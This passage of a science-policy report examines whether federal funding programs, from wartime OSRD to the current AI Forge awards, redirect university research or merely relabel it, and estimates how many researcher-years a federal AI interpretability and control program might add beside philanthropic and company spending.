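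The budget totals allow only a rough estimate of how much relabelling took place. Federal nanoscale research had been under way for more than a decade before 2000, so much of the first year's $464 million probably paid for work that agencies were already doing. If all of it did, and agencies would have kept spending that amount every year, such work would account for about $7 billion over 15 years, or a third of the $20.9 billion total. The other two-thirds would be growth, although some of that could be relabelling too. The calculation ignores inflation, so real growth would be smaller.

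Counts of nanotechnology papers can also rise through relabeling, since a chemist who had studied tiny metal particles since 1990 could start calling them nanoparticles in 2001. Comparing American growth in papers with growth abroad would help only a little. By 2015 almost every country that funded research had a national nanotechnology program, many of them following the American example, so hardly any unaffected countries remained for comparison.

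The initiative may also have attracted researchers by signaling that the money would last. In Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer*, materials researcher Sharon Glotzer said it marked nanotechnology as a field "to which you should bring your best ideas." She was arguing for the initiative, so her comment is better evidence of what its supporters hoped for than of what scientists did. But the signal was more credible than a line in a budget memo because spending on nanotechnology had grown for most of a decade.

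### What went with lasting change

The table compares the three initiatives with the federal AI safety efforts described earlier.

| Feature | OSRD | Strategic Computing | Nanotechnology initiative | AI safety efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the field | Dominant in many military subjects | 13 to 46 percent of federal AI research in 1986 | Large, but partly existing work | Probably small; no official count |
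| Duration | 5 years | 10 years, with deep cuts after the third | Since 2001 | Mostly 1 to 4 years per award |
| Committed buyer | Armed services | Navy for its planner; weaker elsewhere | Defense Department for some uses | Possible military users |
| New institutions | Major laboratories, some of which survive | Start-up companies, many of which failed | A coordination office | One university institute and a center at NIST |
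| Training | A by-product | About 100 doctorates by 1988 | One of several aims | Students on NSF grants |

Whether anyone uses the results seems to depend most on having a committed buyer. Within Strategic Computing, the Navy helped build its planner and came to rely on it, while the Army showed little interest in the driverless vehicle. The comparison is imperfect because the vehicle also posed the harder technical problem, and a buyer could not have solved computer vision in 1987. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program mostly "went where the technology allowed it to go."

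Steady funding seems to matter most for what universities study. The National Research Council credits DARPA's earlier success in computing partly to multiyear contracts, which assured graduate students of support until they finished their doctorates. DARPA also held yearly meetings for its researchers and separate ones for students, which helped turn scattered projects into a community. Most of these students could not stay at the few universities DARPA favored, so they took their methods elsewhere.

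New institutions have a weaker record. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which OSRD supported at the California Institute of Technology, still exists. But Strategic Computing helped launch several companies that depended heavily on DARPA. One of the best known, the computer maker Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. An institution probably lasts only if someone keeps funding it after the initiative ends.

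Federal AI safety efforts have had each feature only in part. AI Forge has government sponsors, but none has publicly promised to use its results, and its awards are too short to train a new student. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants could cover much of a doctorate, but nothing has replaced them. TRAILS and NIST's center are new institutions, but neither works mainly on interpretability or control.

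AI Forge differs most from the earlier initiatives in size. Its awards might amount to about half a percent of federal AI research, well below even the lower estimate for Strategic Computing. The government could also copy the nanotechnology initiative by asking every agency to report its spending on AI safety each year. This would cost little and make any cuts visible, but it would also reward agencies for relabelling other research as AI safety unless the definition were much narrower than DARPA's definition of AI control.

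### Initiatives that failed or faded

People remember these three initiatives because they were large, and a list of famous programs tends to make federal money look more powerful than it is. Including Strategic Computing partly corrects for this, because it failed at its main aim. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail.

One of DARPA's earlier failures was a five-year program on speech understanding, which began in 1971 and cost about $3 million a year. A system from Carnegie Mellon may have met the program's goals, but DARPA and the researchers had not agreed beforehand how to test it, and they disagreed about the result. DARPA did not fund the second five years it had planned, so speech understanding quickly lost its federal support even though the program had a clear goal and had been funded for several years.

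But the program had trained James and Janet Baker, who developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon and earned their doctorates there in 1975. They later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released dictation software that could follow natural speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. An evaluator in 1980 would have called the DARPA program a failure, but by 1997 there was good reason to call it a success. Anyone who judges AI Forge by its first demonstrations could similarly overrate or underrate it.

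Machine translation is a less encouraging case. Researchers had hoped that a dictionary and rules of grammar would be enough to translate between languages, but a system also needed a great deal of knowledge about the world. In 1966 the federal government ended all funding for the subject. Even steady support would not have made those early methods work on the computers of the time. It may also be too early to solve some AI control problems, in which case a larger program would produce more papers but little progress on control.

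The federal government has also changed AI research by restricting what it funds. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct connection to a military purpose. Congress repealed it the following year, but the department kept the policy changes it had already made. Over the next decade, basic research fell from about 60 percent to 42 percent of spending by DARPA's computing office. The amendment does not account for the whole drop, because a new DARPA director who insisted on practical results was responsible for much of it.

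Some of the response was only a change in how people described their work. Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, recalled that his staff wrote their AI proposals to Congress to emphasize possible uses over theory. Researchers would have had good reason to recast their own work in the same way for program managers.

These failures are still a biased sample, because each received enough money to leave a record. A priority that no agency funds leaves no contracts, students or canceled projects for a historian to find. A fairer study would start with every research priority the White House announced in a year such as 1985 or 2000 and count how many led to research.

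## Interviews and surveys: how researchers fit their work to funders' priorities

Scientists who depend on grants say that funders' priorities affect what they study, but that they usually choose among subjects they already know. Some change only the wording of their proposals. When federal agencies began screening grants for unwelcome words in 2025, researchers and agencies quickly changed their wording, but it is hard to tell whether the research changed too.

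### What scientists say they do

Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities and found that how they adapted to funders depended on each country's funding system and the scientist's standing. Adapting changed the research, including its quality and originality. Laudel expected the same in other expensive fields where universities had stopped providing most of the money. Research on large AI models is expensive, but American computer scientists have relied on outside grants for much longer.

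Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, later sorted the responses into four groups: trying to change the funding on offer, changing how they seek money, changing how they use it, and changing the content of their research. Only the last is redirection. A professor who lobbies NSF for an interpretability program, or moves an unchanged project to another funder, responds to priorities without changing what they study.

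A Finnish-led project interviewed research group leaders in six fields at seven Finnish universities and in two fields at two British ones. *Universities, Funding Systems, and the Renewal of the Industrial Knowledge Base* (Luukkonen, 2014) reports that when asked how they chose topics, the leaders most often mentioned scientific developments and discussions with colleagues. Funding opportunities mattered less, and university management hardly at all.

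Some of the group leaders had kept the subject they took up as students or postdocs. Others followed new discoveries and methods, or changed topics often as money became available, though within their group's expertise. Still others ran several lines of research at once so that at least one would be fundable. A laboratory like that could respond to a White House memo by putting more students on an interpretability project it already had. That would be a real but small redirection, and the laboratory could reverse it just as easily if the subject was missing from the next memo.

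Researchers can also promise a funder one thing and do another, which sociologists call window dressing. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed the interview research and concluded that window dressing is important but that funders' priorities still influence topics. Researchers move toward mainstream, applied and low-risk work, partly because they expect reviewers to prefer it. Reviewers also favor applicants with a record in the subject, which makes it harder to change subjects. Some scientists therefore start new work with money from a grant for something else. A count of grants titled "AI control" may therefore include old research and miss a researcher's first control experiment if a robotics grant paid for it.

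Luukkonen cites an earlier study by Gläser and colleagues in which researchers in the middle of the performance range were the most vulnerable to funders' priorities. The best could usually get money for what they already wanted to do, and the weakest did little research. If this holds in computer science, AI Forge may be poorly suited to redirecting researchers, because its limit of one abstract per university favors the strongest groups.

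One weakness of these accounts is that scientists may prefer to say they follow ideas rather than money, and few will volunteer that they misled a funder. The Finnish project interviewed group leaders, who have more to lose by switching topics than their students do. None of this research was designed to study AI safety, and machine learning may be less sensitive to federal priorities than most fields. Luukkonen notes that researchers whose work is close to practical applications can have more funders to choose from.

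### Money, time and freedom

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), an overview of the economics of grants, cites a study by Scott Stern which found that researchers will accept lower pay in return for the freedom to choose their own questions. It also notes that a funder may be unable to enforce how a researcher uses a grant. Both points make it attractive to relabel work to fit a funder's priorities, because the researcher can take the grant and still choose the questions.

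Researchers can be strongly tempted to relabel their old work instead of changing it. In the earlier example of switching costs, a professor who studies image classifiers gained $30,000 by applying for an interpretability grant, after subtracting $20,000 for the time spent adapting the research. Rewriting the proposal around the old research might cost only $2,000, for a gain of $48,000. But if reviewers recognized relabelled proposals often enough to halve their chance of success, the application's expected value would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, less than the $150,000 value of an ordinary application. Competent reviewers could therefore do more to redirect research than a larger budget would.

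Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors what they would do with a grant they could spend on any research. The survey drew 4,175 active researchers from all major fields at about 150 universities. Only about 3 percent of those invited completed it, though they resembled those who did not in their grants and publications. Each respondent considered a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and chose the two most important changes it would allow.

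| Change | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Most professors, then, would do more of what they already do if given a free choice. Larger grants made them somewhat more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to try unrelated ones, but changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

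Myers and Tham also estimated how professors weigh money against time. In their model, the value of a grant is

*v* = *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the duration in years, and γ is the weight on money. They put γ at about 0.8, so a 1 percent increase in money is worth nearly four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

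How much money a professor would give up for an extra year depends on the grant. By this formula, a professor with $1 million for five years would give up about $45,000 for a sixth. For an AI Forge award at the first call's cap of $1.5 million for one year, a second year would be worth about $240,000, though this estimate is an extrapolation because the hypothetical grants lasted at least two years. Still, DARPA could probably offer longer awards for somewhat less money without losing applicants. The main benefit might be a different set of applicants, since Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do.

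### What happened when words became risky

In October 2024 the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF grants with an appendix of about 700 keywords. The report came with no funding and had no force until NSF acted on it. In early 2025 President Trump signed orders against diversity programs, and NSF staff began screening active grants with a list that closely matched the appendix, according to news reports cited in *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026). By January 2026 NSF had reportedly canceled or suspended 1,996 grants.

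Rohner and colleagues studied how economists responded, using 28,081 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists post these papers before journals review them, so changes show up quickly. The researchers tracked 197 flagged terms and used a language model to separate different meanings of the same word, such as racial "equity" and "equity" as shares in a company. They compared papers from universities that rely heavily on federal research money with those from universities that rely on it less.

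After 2024, the share of papers with a flagged term about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. This was a substantial fall, since about 11 percent of all the papers contained such a term. But the result is fairly fragile. Its statistical significance is borderline, and when Rohner and colleagues tracked individual economists according to their own university, the fall was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

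About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these topics, and the rest from papers that mentioned them in passing. The decline in the first group looks like researchers changing topics, but some of it could be rewording. An economist who kept studying mothers' wages but avoided every flagged term would disappear from the count.

The decline was about the same when Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that credited federal funding. Only 6.5 percent of the American papers credited NSF. So a federal signal can apparently influence researchers who have no grant at stake. But this signal came with canceled grants and heavy press coverage, and it was about which topics to avoid. Researchers need new skills to take up AI control, but not to drop a topic.

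The best evidence on the wording of grants comes from NIH. In March 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (on diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the public summaries of 37,790 continuing awards before and after that instruction. Of the 5,461 summaries that had contained a term NIH later screened for, about 40 percent contained no such terms a year later, compared with 0.08 percent in the previous year.

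Reviewers then examined 70 projects whose summaries had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. In 49, the new summary changed a stated aim or another part of the study that concerned the group, and in 20 it changed only the wording. The summaries suggest that most of these projects had changed direction.

Records from outside the grant system are less clear, but the research seems to have changed less than the summaries did. Across the wider set of awards, about 6 percent of projects later registered a new clinical trial that named the population, whether or not their summaries had dropped it. Among existing trials, 7 of 45 removed the population from their entry criteria when the summary had dropped it, compared with 5 of 105 when it had not, but these numbers are small. NIH had demanded the summary edits, so this was not relabelling by choice, and we don't know who made each edit.

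Researchers had earlier adopted much of the same vocabulary without such an order. Xie and colleagues found that the share of new NIH awards containing a screened term rose from 6.4 percent in fiscal year 2015 to 15.8 percent in 2024, and that the share rose similarly among awards to the same scientists. NSF awards followed the same trend. Some of these scientists may have taken up new questions, but many were probably writing in the style of the time. "Interpretability," "control," and "super intelligence" could spread through grant proposals in the same way.

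### Why "AI control" is easy to relabel

Many existing projects fit DARPA's broad definition of AI control. A robotics group that keeps a mechanical arm from hitting people could apply without lying, and so could a software group that proves programs meet their specifications or a group that trains chatbots to follow instructions. When researchers relabel their work, they usually choose the accurate description most likely to win funding.

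Sociologists call such labels umbrella terms. Gläser and Laudel explain that these terms help scientists win support for work they can't yet describe precisely, but can also suggest a joint effort where none exists. In nanotechnology, for instance, many researchers stayed in their original disciplines. Broad terms can also help agencies, because they let a program officer report more activity on a White House priority without paying for new work.

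A narrower requirement would be harder to satisfy with an old project. DARPA could require anyone applying for control funding to test a safeguard against a model that is trying to get around it. The robotics group would then have to design a new experiment or apply elsewhere. But the requirement would exclude useful work on correcting ordinary mistakes, and in a new field it might leave too few qualified applicants.

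### How a shared label can change the work

Some relabelling is arguably worth tolerating, because researchers who share a label may attend the same workshops, review each other's proposals and hire each other's students. A robotics researcher who adopted the label for funding might meet someone studying deceptive models and start a joint project. DARPA helped make "explainable AI" a common name, which researchers outside its program could use to find one another.

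Gläser and Laudel describe a cycle in which scientists make claims to win funding and funders later expect them to deliver. If a group says its uncertainty estimates will help people control AI agents, a program manager can ask for a test on an agent at the next review. This pressure depends on someone checking the group's progress, and DARPA checks more closely than most grant agencies.

Students may take the "AI control" label more literally than their supervisors. Some group leaders in Luukkonen's project gave their riskiest new questions to willing doctoral students. A professor could win an AI control grant with familiar work and let one student try something new, and that student might be the grant's main contribution to the field.

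Whether this happens seems to depend partly on what other money researchers have. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 comparison of national research programs in the Netherlands and Canada. Dutch scientists used the programs to expand their specialties in line with the priorities, while Canadians used them to keep existing research going. According to the comparison, this was partly because the Dutch scientists had steadier basic funding, which left them free to add new work. By that reasoning, American professors who are short of money are likely to use an AI control grant to keep their existing research going. Cuts to general research budgets would make a targeted AI program less effective even if its own budget were not cut.

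### Telling relabelling from redirection

An evaluator could look for the following signs by comparing a group's work before and after an award.

| What to compare | Sign of relabelling | Sign of redirection | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The same experiments and measures of success | Experiments that the old question did not need | Old tools can be useful for new questions |
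| Citations | A few control papers in the introduction | Control papers that supply methods or results to build on | A young field has little to cite |
| Collaborators | The same co-authors | Co-authors or students who specialize in control | A group may learn the subject on its own |

No single row is enough, because a researcher who moves from attacks on image classifiers to attacks on AI agents might keep the same methods and co-authors but ask a new question. The evaluator should also ignore papers from the first few months after an award, since they usually report work that was already under way.

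Interviews can help explain the changes. Laudel and Gläser (2014), in *Beyond breakthrough research*, studied 40 researchers in seven European countries, across the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering, and social sciences and humanities. Thirty-two had large grants from the European Research Council, four had applied without success and four had not applied. Before each interview, they mapped the person's publications by topic. They used the map to ask when and why the research had changed, and asked about funding later so that people would be less likely to fit their account to a theory about money. They also asked what the person would have done if the proposal had failed, a direct question about additionality.

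The same approach would suit AI Forge, with more unsuccessful applicants for comparison. Suppose that 6 of 20 winning groups changed both their methods and the literature they built on, and that 3 of 20 groups that narrowly missed an award did the same. The awards would then have redirected about three groups, even if all 20 winners now described their work as AI control.

A survey could reach more people, but Gläser and Laudel warn that opinion polls about the effects of research policy are useless. They prefer surveys about what happened. Asking AI researchers whether federal priorities influence them would mostly measure how they like to see themselves. It would be better to ask which project they last dropped, what replaced it, and who paid for each.

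## Federal money beside company, philanthropic and foreign money, with a worked estimate

Philanthropies expected to give well over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and Anthropic alone probably spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing for safety work. AI Forge, the main federal program on interpretability and control, might award $15 million a year. That would add the equivalent of roughly 20 full-time researchers to a field of perhaps 750 people.

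### Philanthropic and foreign money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charitable grants platform, lists 13 philanthropic funders. The table combines the bulletin's figures with Coefficient Giving's own and adds government programs for comparison.

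| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Reported for 2025, forecast for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Reported for 2025, estimate for 2026 |
| Eleven other philanthropies | About $150 million | About $830 million | Mostly estimates, with some money counted twice |
| UK Alignment Project | No yearly figure | Over £27 million in total | Reported |
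| AI Forge | None | Perhaps $15 million a year once running | Estimate |
| NSF, all AI research | $636 million (fiscal year 2024) | Over $700 million a year | Reported; safety share unknown |

Only part of the philanthropic money goes to interpretability or control, and no funder publishes the split. But some individual grants are comparable in size to a federal program. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that helped establish AI control as a field. That is at least $35 million a year, more than twice what AI Forge might award to all US universities combined. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, reported more than $30 million in recent commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

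Most of these large grants go to independent organizations, so university researchers still have reason to want federal money. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is closer to NSF because it concentrates on academic research. In early 2025 it chose 27 AI safety projects, with grants averaging about $370,000. Private funding can also be slow. The foundation's call for interpretability proposals closed in May 2026, and Manifund notes that it had planned to decide by the end of the summer but had announced no winners by November 1.

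Philanthropic money can also arrive very fast. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him start an institute for AI safety research. AI Forge has moved far more slowly.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund worth about $35 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, so only part of the sum is British public money, and some of it also appears in other rows of the table. The chipmaker NVIDIA has separately promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, also well above AI Forge's likely awards.

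Philanthropic funding for AI safety depends heavily on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. They provide most of the funds for Coefficient Giving, which accounts for more than half of the 2026 total in Manifund's list. Moskovitz also provides nearly half of the latest main grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large safety funder. If they stopped funding this work, many laboratories would lose their main income at once. A modest federal program would help keep the field going in that case, even if it added few researchers in an ordinary year.

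### What AI companies spend

Companies publish little about their safety budgets, but Anthropic has released some figures on computing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI laboratories report how they divide their computing power. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

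Converting that share into dollars requires an estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing for research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. At that rate, if research and development accounted for 25 percent of the total, 6 percent of that portion would be about $600 million a year, or 40 times AI Forge's possible awards. If it accounted for only 10 percent, the figure would still be about $240 million.

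These are rough numbers from a single week, and "safety work" covers more than interpretability and control. They are also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less computing than training a leading model, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A company could therefore assign many people to safety and still show a small share.

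Estimates of AI safety staff vary even more. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson's definition of a safety job is unclear, so the count may include people who moderate content or write policy.

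A narrower estimate for September 2025, covering only technical research, is 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. By the same estimate, about 620 people worked at technical AI safety organizations worldwide, including roughly 100 in American university groups. About 120 of the 620 were at organizations that work mainly on interpretability, and 11 were at organizations that work mainly on control.

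The figure for control is certainly too low, because the estimate puts each organization in a single category and so doesn't count control researchers at Anthropic or the UK institute under control. The estimate also misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a specialist group. The roughly 1,000 safety papers at two major conferences in 2026 probably had far more than 620 authors, though many work on safety only some of the time. Replacing the company figures with Olson's 373 raises the total to about 900. A field of 600 to 900 full-time people, with a midpoint of 750, is a reasonable basis for comparison.

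### NSF's budget, and what a priority displaces

NSF pays for far more computer science at universities than DARPA's program could, so its finances matter more for the field in the long run. Congress has protected NSF's budget from most of the cuts the White House wanted. NSF had $9.06 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request* page. Congress kept the agency at that level for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

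The White House asked for $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $8.75 billion and barred NSF from cutting any research division by more than 5 percent of its 2024 funding, according to Griffin (2026), who writes for a grant-services company. For 2027 the White House again asked for about $4 billion. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion in April 2026, which would be 20 percent less than the year before, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The 2027 request also included a separate $900 million for a research icebreaker (APS News, 2026), which is more than NSF spends on AI in a year.

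Individual grants were ended even though the total stayed stable. Griffin's *NSF in June 2026* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, ended 1,752 NSF grants in April and May 2025. They were worth $1.4 billion, or about $800,000 each, according to Griffin's *Congress Approved $8.75 Billion for NSF* (2026). Rohner and colleagues' figure of 1,996 covers a longer period and includes suspended grants. Probably few of the lost grants were about interpretability, since NSF was mainly targeting work on diversity. But a professor deciding whether to start a five-year project on AI control now has to consider that the government might end the grant early.

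NSF expected to make about 10,000 new awards in fiscal year 2026 (Cummings, 2026, *Congress Saves NSF from 57% Cut, Funds 10,000 New Awards*). Griffin reports that the agency has cut the number of reviewers for each proposal from three to two, which may make it harder to spot old projects that applicants have relabelled.

The administration's 2026 request also shows how a priority can gain a larger share of a research budget with little new money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), AI was one of three "critical activities" that the White House wanted to protect while cutting the rest of NSF. NSF planned to spend $655 million on AI, 3 percent more than in 2024, while all its other spending would have fallen by about 61 percent. AI's share of the budget would have risen from 7 to 17 percent, almost entirely because of the cuts to other spending.

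Even with the 3 percent increase, the researchers most likely to study interpretability would have had less NSF money available to them. NSF planned to cut AI spending in its computer science directorate by 17 percent, from $342 million to $285 million, while raising it in biology from $20 million to $50 million and in the geosciences from $2 million to $24 million. NSF still listed explainability and robustness among the subjects it would support, but a university group working on either would have competed for a smaller pool.

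Congress rejected that budget, but the same choice arises in a milder form whenever funding is flat. If NSF moves $20 million into AI control, some other subject loses $20 million. The AI safety field grows if that money comes from database research, but if it comes from adversarial robustness, people may only move from one safety topic to another.

Deep cuts could also push more researchers toward a protected subject. Cummings estimates that an applicant's chance of winning an NSF grant would have fallen from about one in four to one in 14 under the White House's request. For the database professor in the earlier example, that would reduce the expected value of an ordinary $600,000 application from $150,000 to about $43,000. Applying for the $1 million interpretability grant would then be worth about $157,000 more, enough to cover the $120,000 cost of switching. If the professor switched,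 interpretability would gain a researcher and database research would lose one. But desperate applicants would also have more reason to relabel their existing work, and the extra competition would soon lower everyone's chance of winning the interpretability grant.

### Computing power and people

University researchers have far less computing power than the companies whose models they study, and the gap has been growing quickly. Anthropic spent an estimated $433 million on computing in 2023 (You). At its latest quarterly rate, it would spend about 90 times as much over a full year.

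The government's main response is the National AI Research Resource. Public accounts of the program tend to report the number of teams and students, but not how much computing each received. If each of its roughly 600 teams got $100,000 worth of computing, the total would be $60 million, or about what Anthropic spends in 13 hours.

NSF is trying to widen access. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that NSF announced state and regional computing hubs in August 2026 and started a new center to manage research infrastructure in September. But the hubs are mainly for using AI in science, so an interpretability group would have to compete with chemists and astronomers for time on them.

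A shortage of money explains the gap better than a shortage of machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A university with a large enough grant could rent some of the remaining capacity. Much interpretability research also needs only a small model and a few processors. The gap matters most for experiments on the newest systems, where a university also needs the company's permission to look inside the model.

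Nobody seems to have counted how many academics have left for companies to work on safety, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Sam Bowman had moved to Anthropic by the time his alignment research group at New York University closed in 2024. Funders lose people too. In July 2026, the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program left for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November.

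Coefficient Giving now encourages the organizations it funds to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for staff. It also wants to draw people out of AI companies to start new safety organizations. A university paying ordinary academic salaries must therefore compete with both companies and nonprofits.

Some philanthropies pay people directly to change fields. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. The federal system has no equivalent. AI Forge allows each university only one abstract, and a doctoral student who wanted to leave robotics for AI control could have BlueDot's decision before the university had chosen which group should submit it.

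### A worked estimate

How many researchers could a federal program add? We can estimate the number of added researcher-years, *R*, as

*R* = (*B* ÷ *c*) × *a* × *s*

where *B* is the annual budget, *c* is the cost of one researcher for a year, *a* is additionality and *s* is the share of the work that is really on the subject. Suppose an agency funds 20 projects at $1.5 million each, and a researcher-year costs $200,000. The $30 million budget pays for 150 researcher-years. If half of that work would not have happened otherwise, and 70 percent of it is on the subject, the program adds about 52.

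Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. Abstracts for AI Forge's second cycle were due on November 6, 2026, and Manifund confirms that the cycle's awards are worth about $1.5 million over one year. The number of awards is unknown, so the estimate uses low, middle and high cases of 5, 10 and 20 awards a year.

The cost of a researcher-year is harder to find. Schmidt Sciences is offering $160,000 to researchers who join its AI institute for a year in 2027. Adding 50 percent for university overhead, a fairly typical rate, gives $240,000. A doctoral student costs less, perhaps $120,000 with tuition and overhead, so a group with equal numbers of each would average about $180,000 per researcher-year. I therefore take $200,000 as a fair middle value.

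Federal policy could change this number. The administration wants to cap overhead at 15 percent, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), although Congress rejected the idea the previous year. Under that cap, the $160,000 researcher would cost the agency $184,000 instead of $240,000. But the university would still pay for the building and administrators, so it might take on fewer federal projects.

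No one has measured additionality for AI safety grants. The nearest figure is the 35 to 40 percent shortfall in the stem cell study, which suggests a middle value of about 0.4, although that study measured citations rather than funded projects. The low case uses 0.2 because philanthropic money is now plentiful. Coefficient Giving writes that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them." If so, a federal grant may only move someone from another safety group, without adding anyone to the field. The high case, 0.7, applies if most of the winners had no other way to pay for the work.

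DARPA's June list gives a rough guide to the share of work on the subject. Ten of its 15 challenges were on interpretability or control, so about two-thirds of the work would be on those subjects if awards were spread evenly and every team did the work its title described. The low case assumes that 40 percent of this work is relabelled, which lowers the share to 0.4.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
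| Awards a year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Annual budget | $7.5 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Cost per researcher-year | $250,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Researcher-years paid for | 30 | 75 | 200 |
| Additionality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share on the subject | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Researcher-years added** | **2** | **20** | **93** |

The middle case adds less than 3 percent to a field of 750 people, and the high case adds about 12 percent. The low case is too small to notice. Technical AI safety organizations have been adding staff at roughly 21 percent a year, or about 160 people at the field's present size. The middle case equals about six weeks of growth at that rate, and the high case about seven months.

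The high and low cases differ by a factor of almost 40, mostly because of the budget and additionality. DARPA directly controls only the budget.

The extreme cases are less likely than the table implies, because additionality tends to be lower when the share of work on the subject is higher. An established interpretability group will spend nearly all its grant on interpretability, but would have done much of that work anyway. A robotics group might do nothing on AI control without the grant, and then spend much of the grant on robotics. If the established group's additionality is 0.2 and its share on the subject is 0.9, 18 percent of its funded work is both additional and on the subject. If the robotics group's values are 0.8 and 0.3, the figure is 24 percent. Both figures are below the middle case's 27 percent, so 20 researcher-years may be a little optimistic for a $15 million program.

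The result looks different for control in the narrow sense specialists use. Only two of the 15 challenges, on secure containment and on testing for deception, come close to it. In the middle case they would account for about four added researcher-years. Redwood's new funding could pay for far more, about 70 people a year even at $500,000 each for salaries and computing. But few university groups work on this kind of control, so four more researchers with their own students could make a visible difference there.

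By the same formula, the government would need to spend about $56 million a year, at the middle values, to add 75 researcher-years annually, a tenth of the field. That is about 8 percent of what NSF says it invests in AI. The Defense Department already funds university research on a similar scale. In October 2026 it announced $150 million for 20 teams at 57 institutions, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). Those awards average $7.5 million over five years, the same yearly rate as AI Forge but long enough to fund a student through a doctorate. An agency that wanted to spend $56 million a year could therefore afford it. The White House office that helps write the priorities could not, because its budget is $8.0 million, with about 33 staff positions, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

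### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the work a grant pays for, so it undervalues training. Suppose five years of doctoral funding cost $600,000 and the graduate then works on interpretability for another ten years. The formula counts five researcher-years at most and omits the ten that other employers pay for. If the student would otherwise have studied something else, those ten years belong in the total. A program that spent $15 million a year on doctoral students could therefore have about three times the effect the formula gives, provided the graduates stayed in the field.

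Access to computing changes how much each researcher can do, which a count of researchers doesn't measure. With enough processors, a student might finish in a month an experiment that would otherwise take a year or be impossible. Access to models could matter even more and cost the government very little. If NIST's center persuaded one company to let 50 university groups study the internals of a recent model, that might help interpretability more than several AI Forge awards would. But the company would be taking a real security risk, and might refuse or demand control over what the researchers published.

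The government could also work through companies. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow's memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends joint research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability organizations, along with prizes and tax credits. It also proposes that federal buyers favor AI systems whose inner workings people can understand, by treating a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

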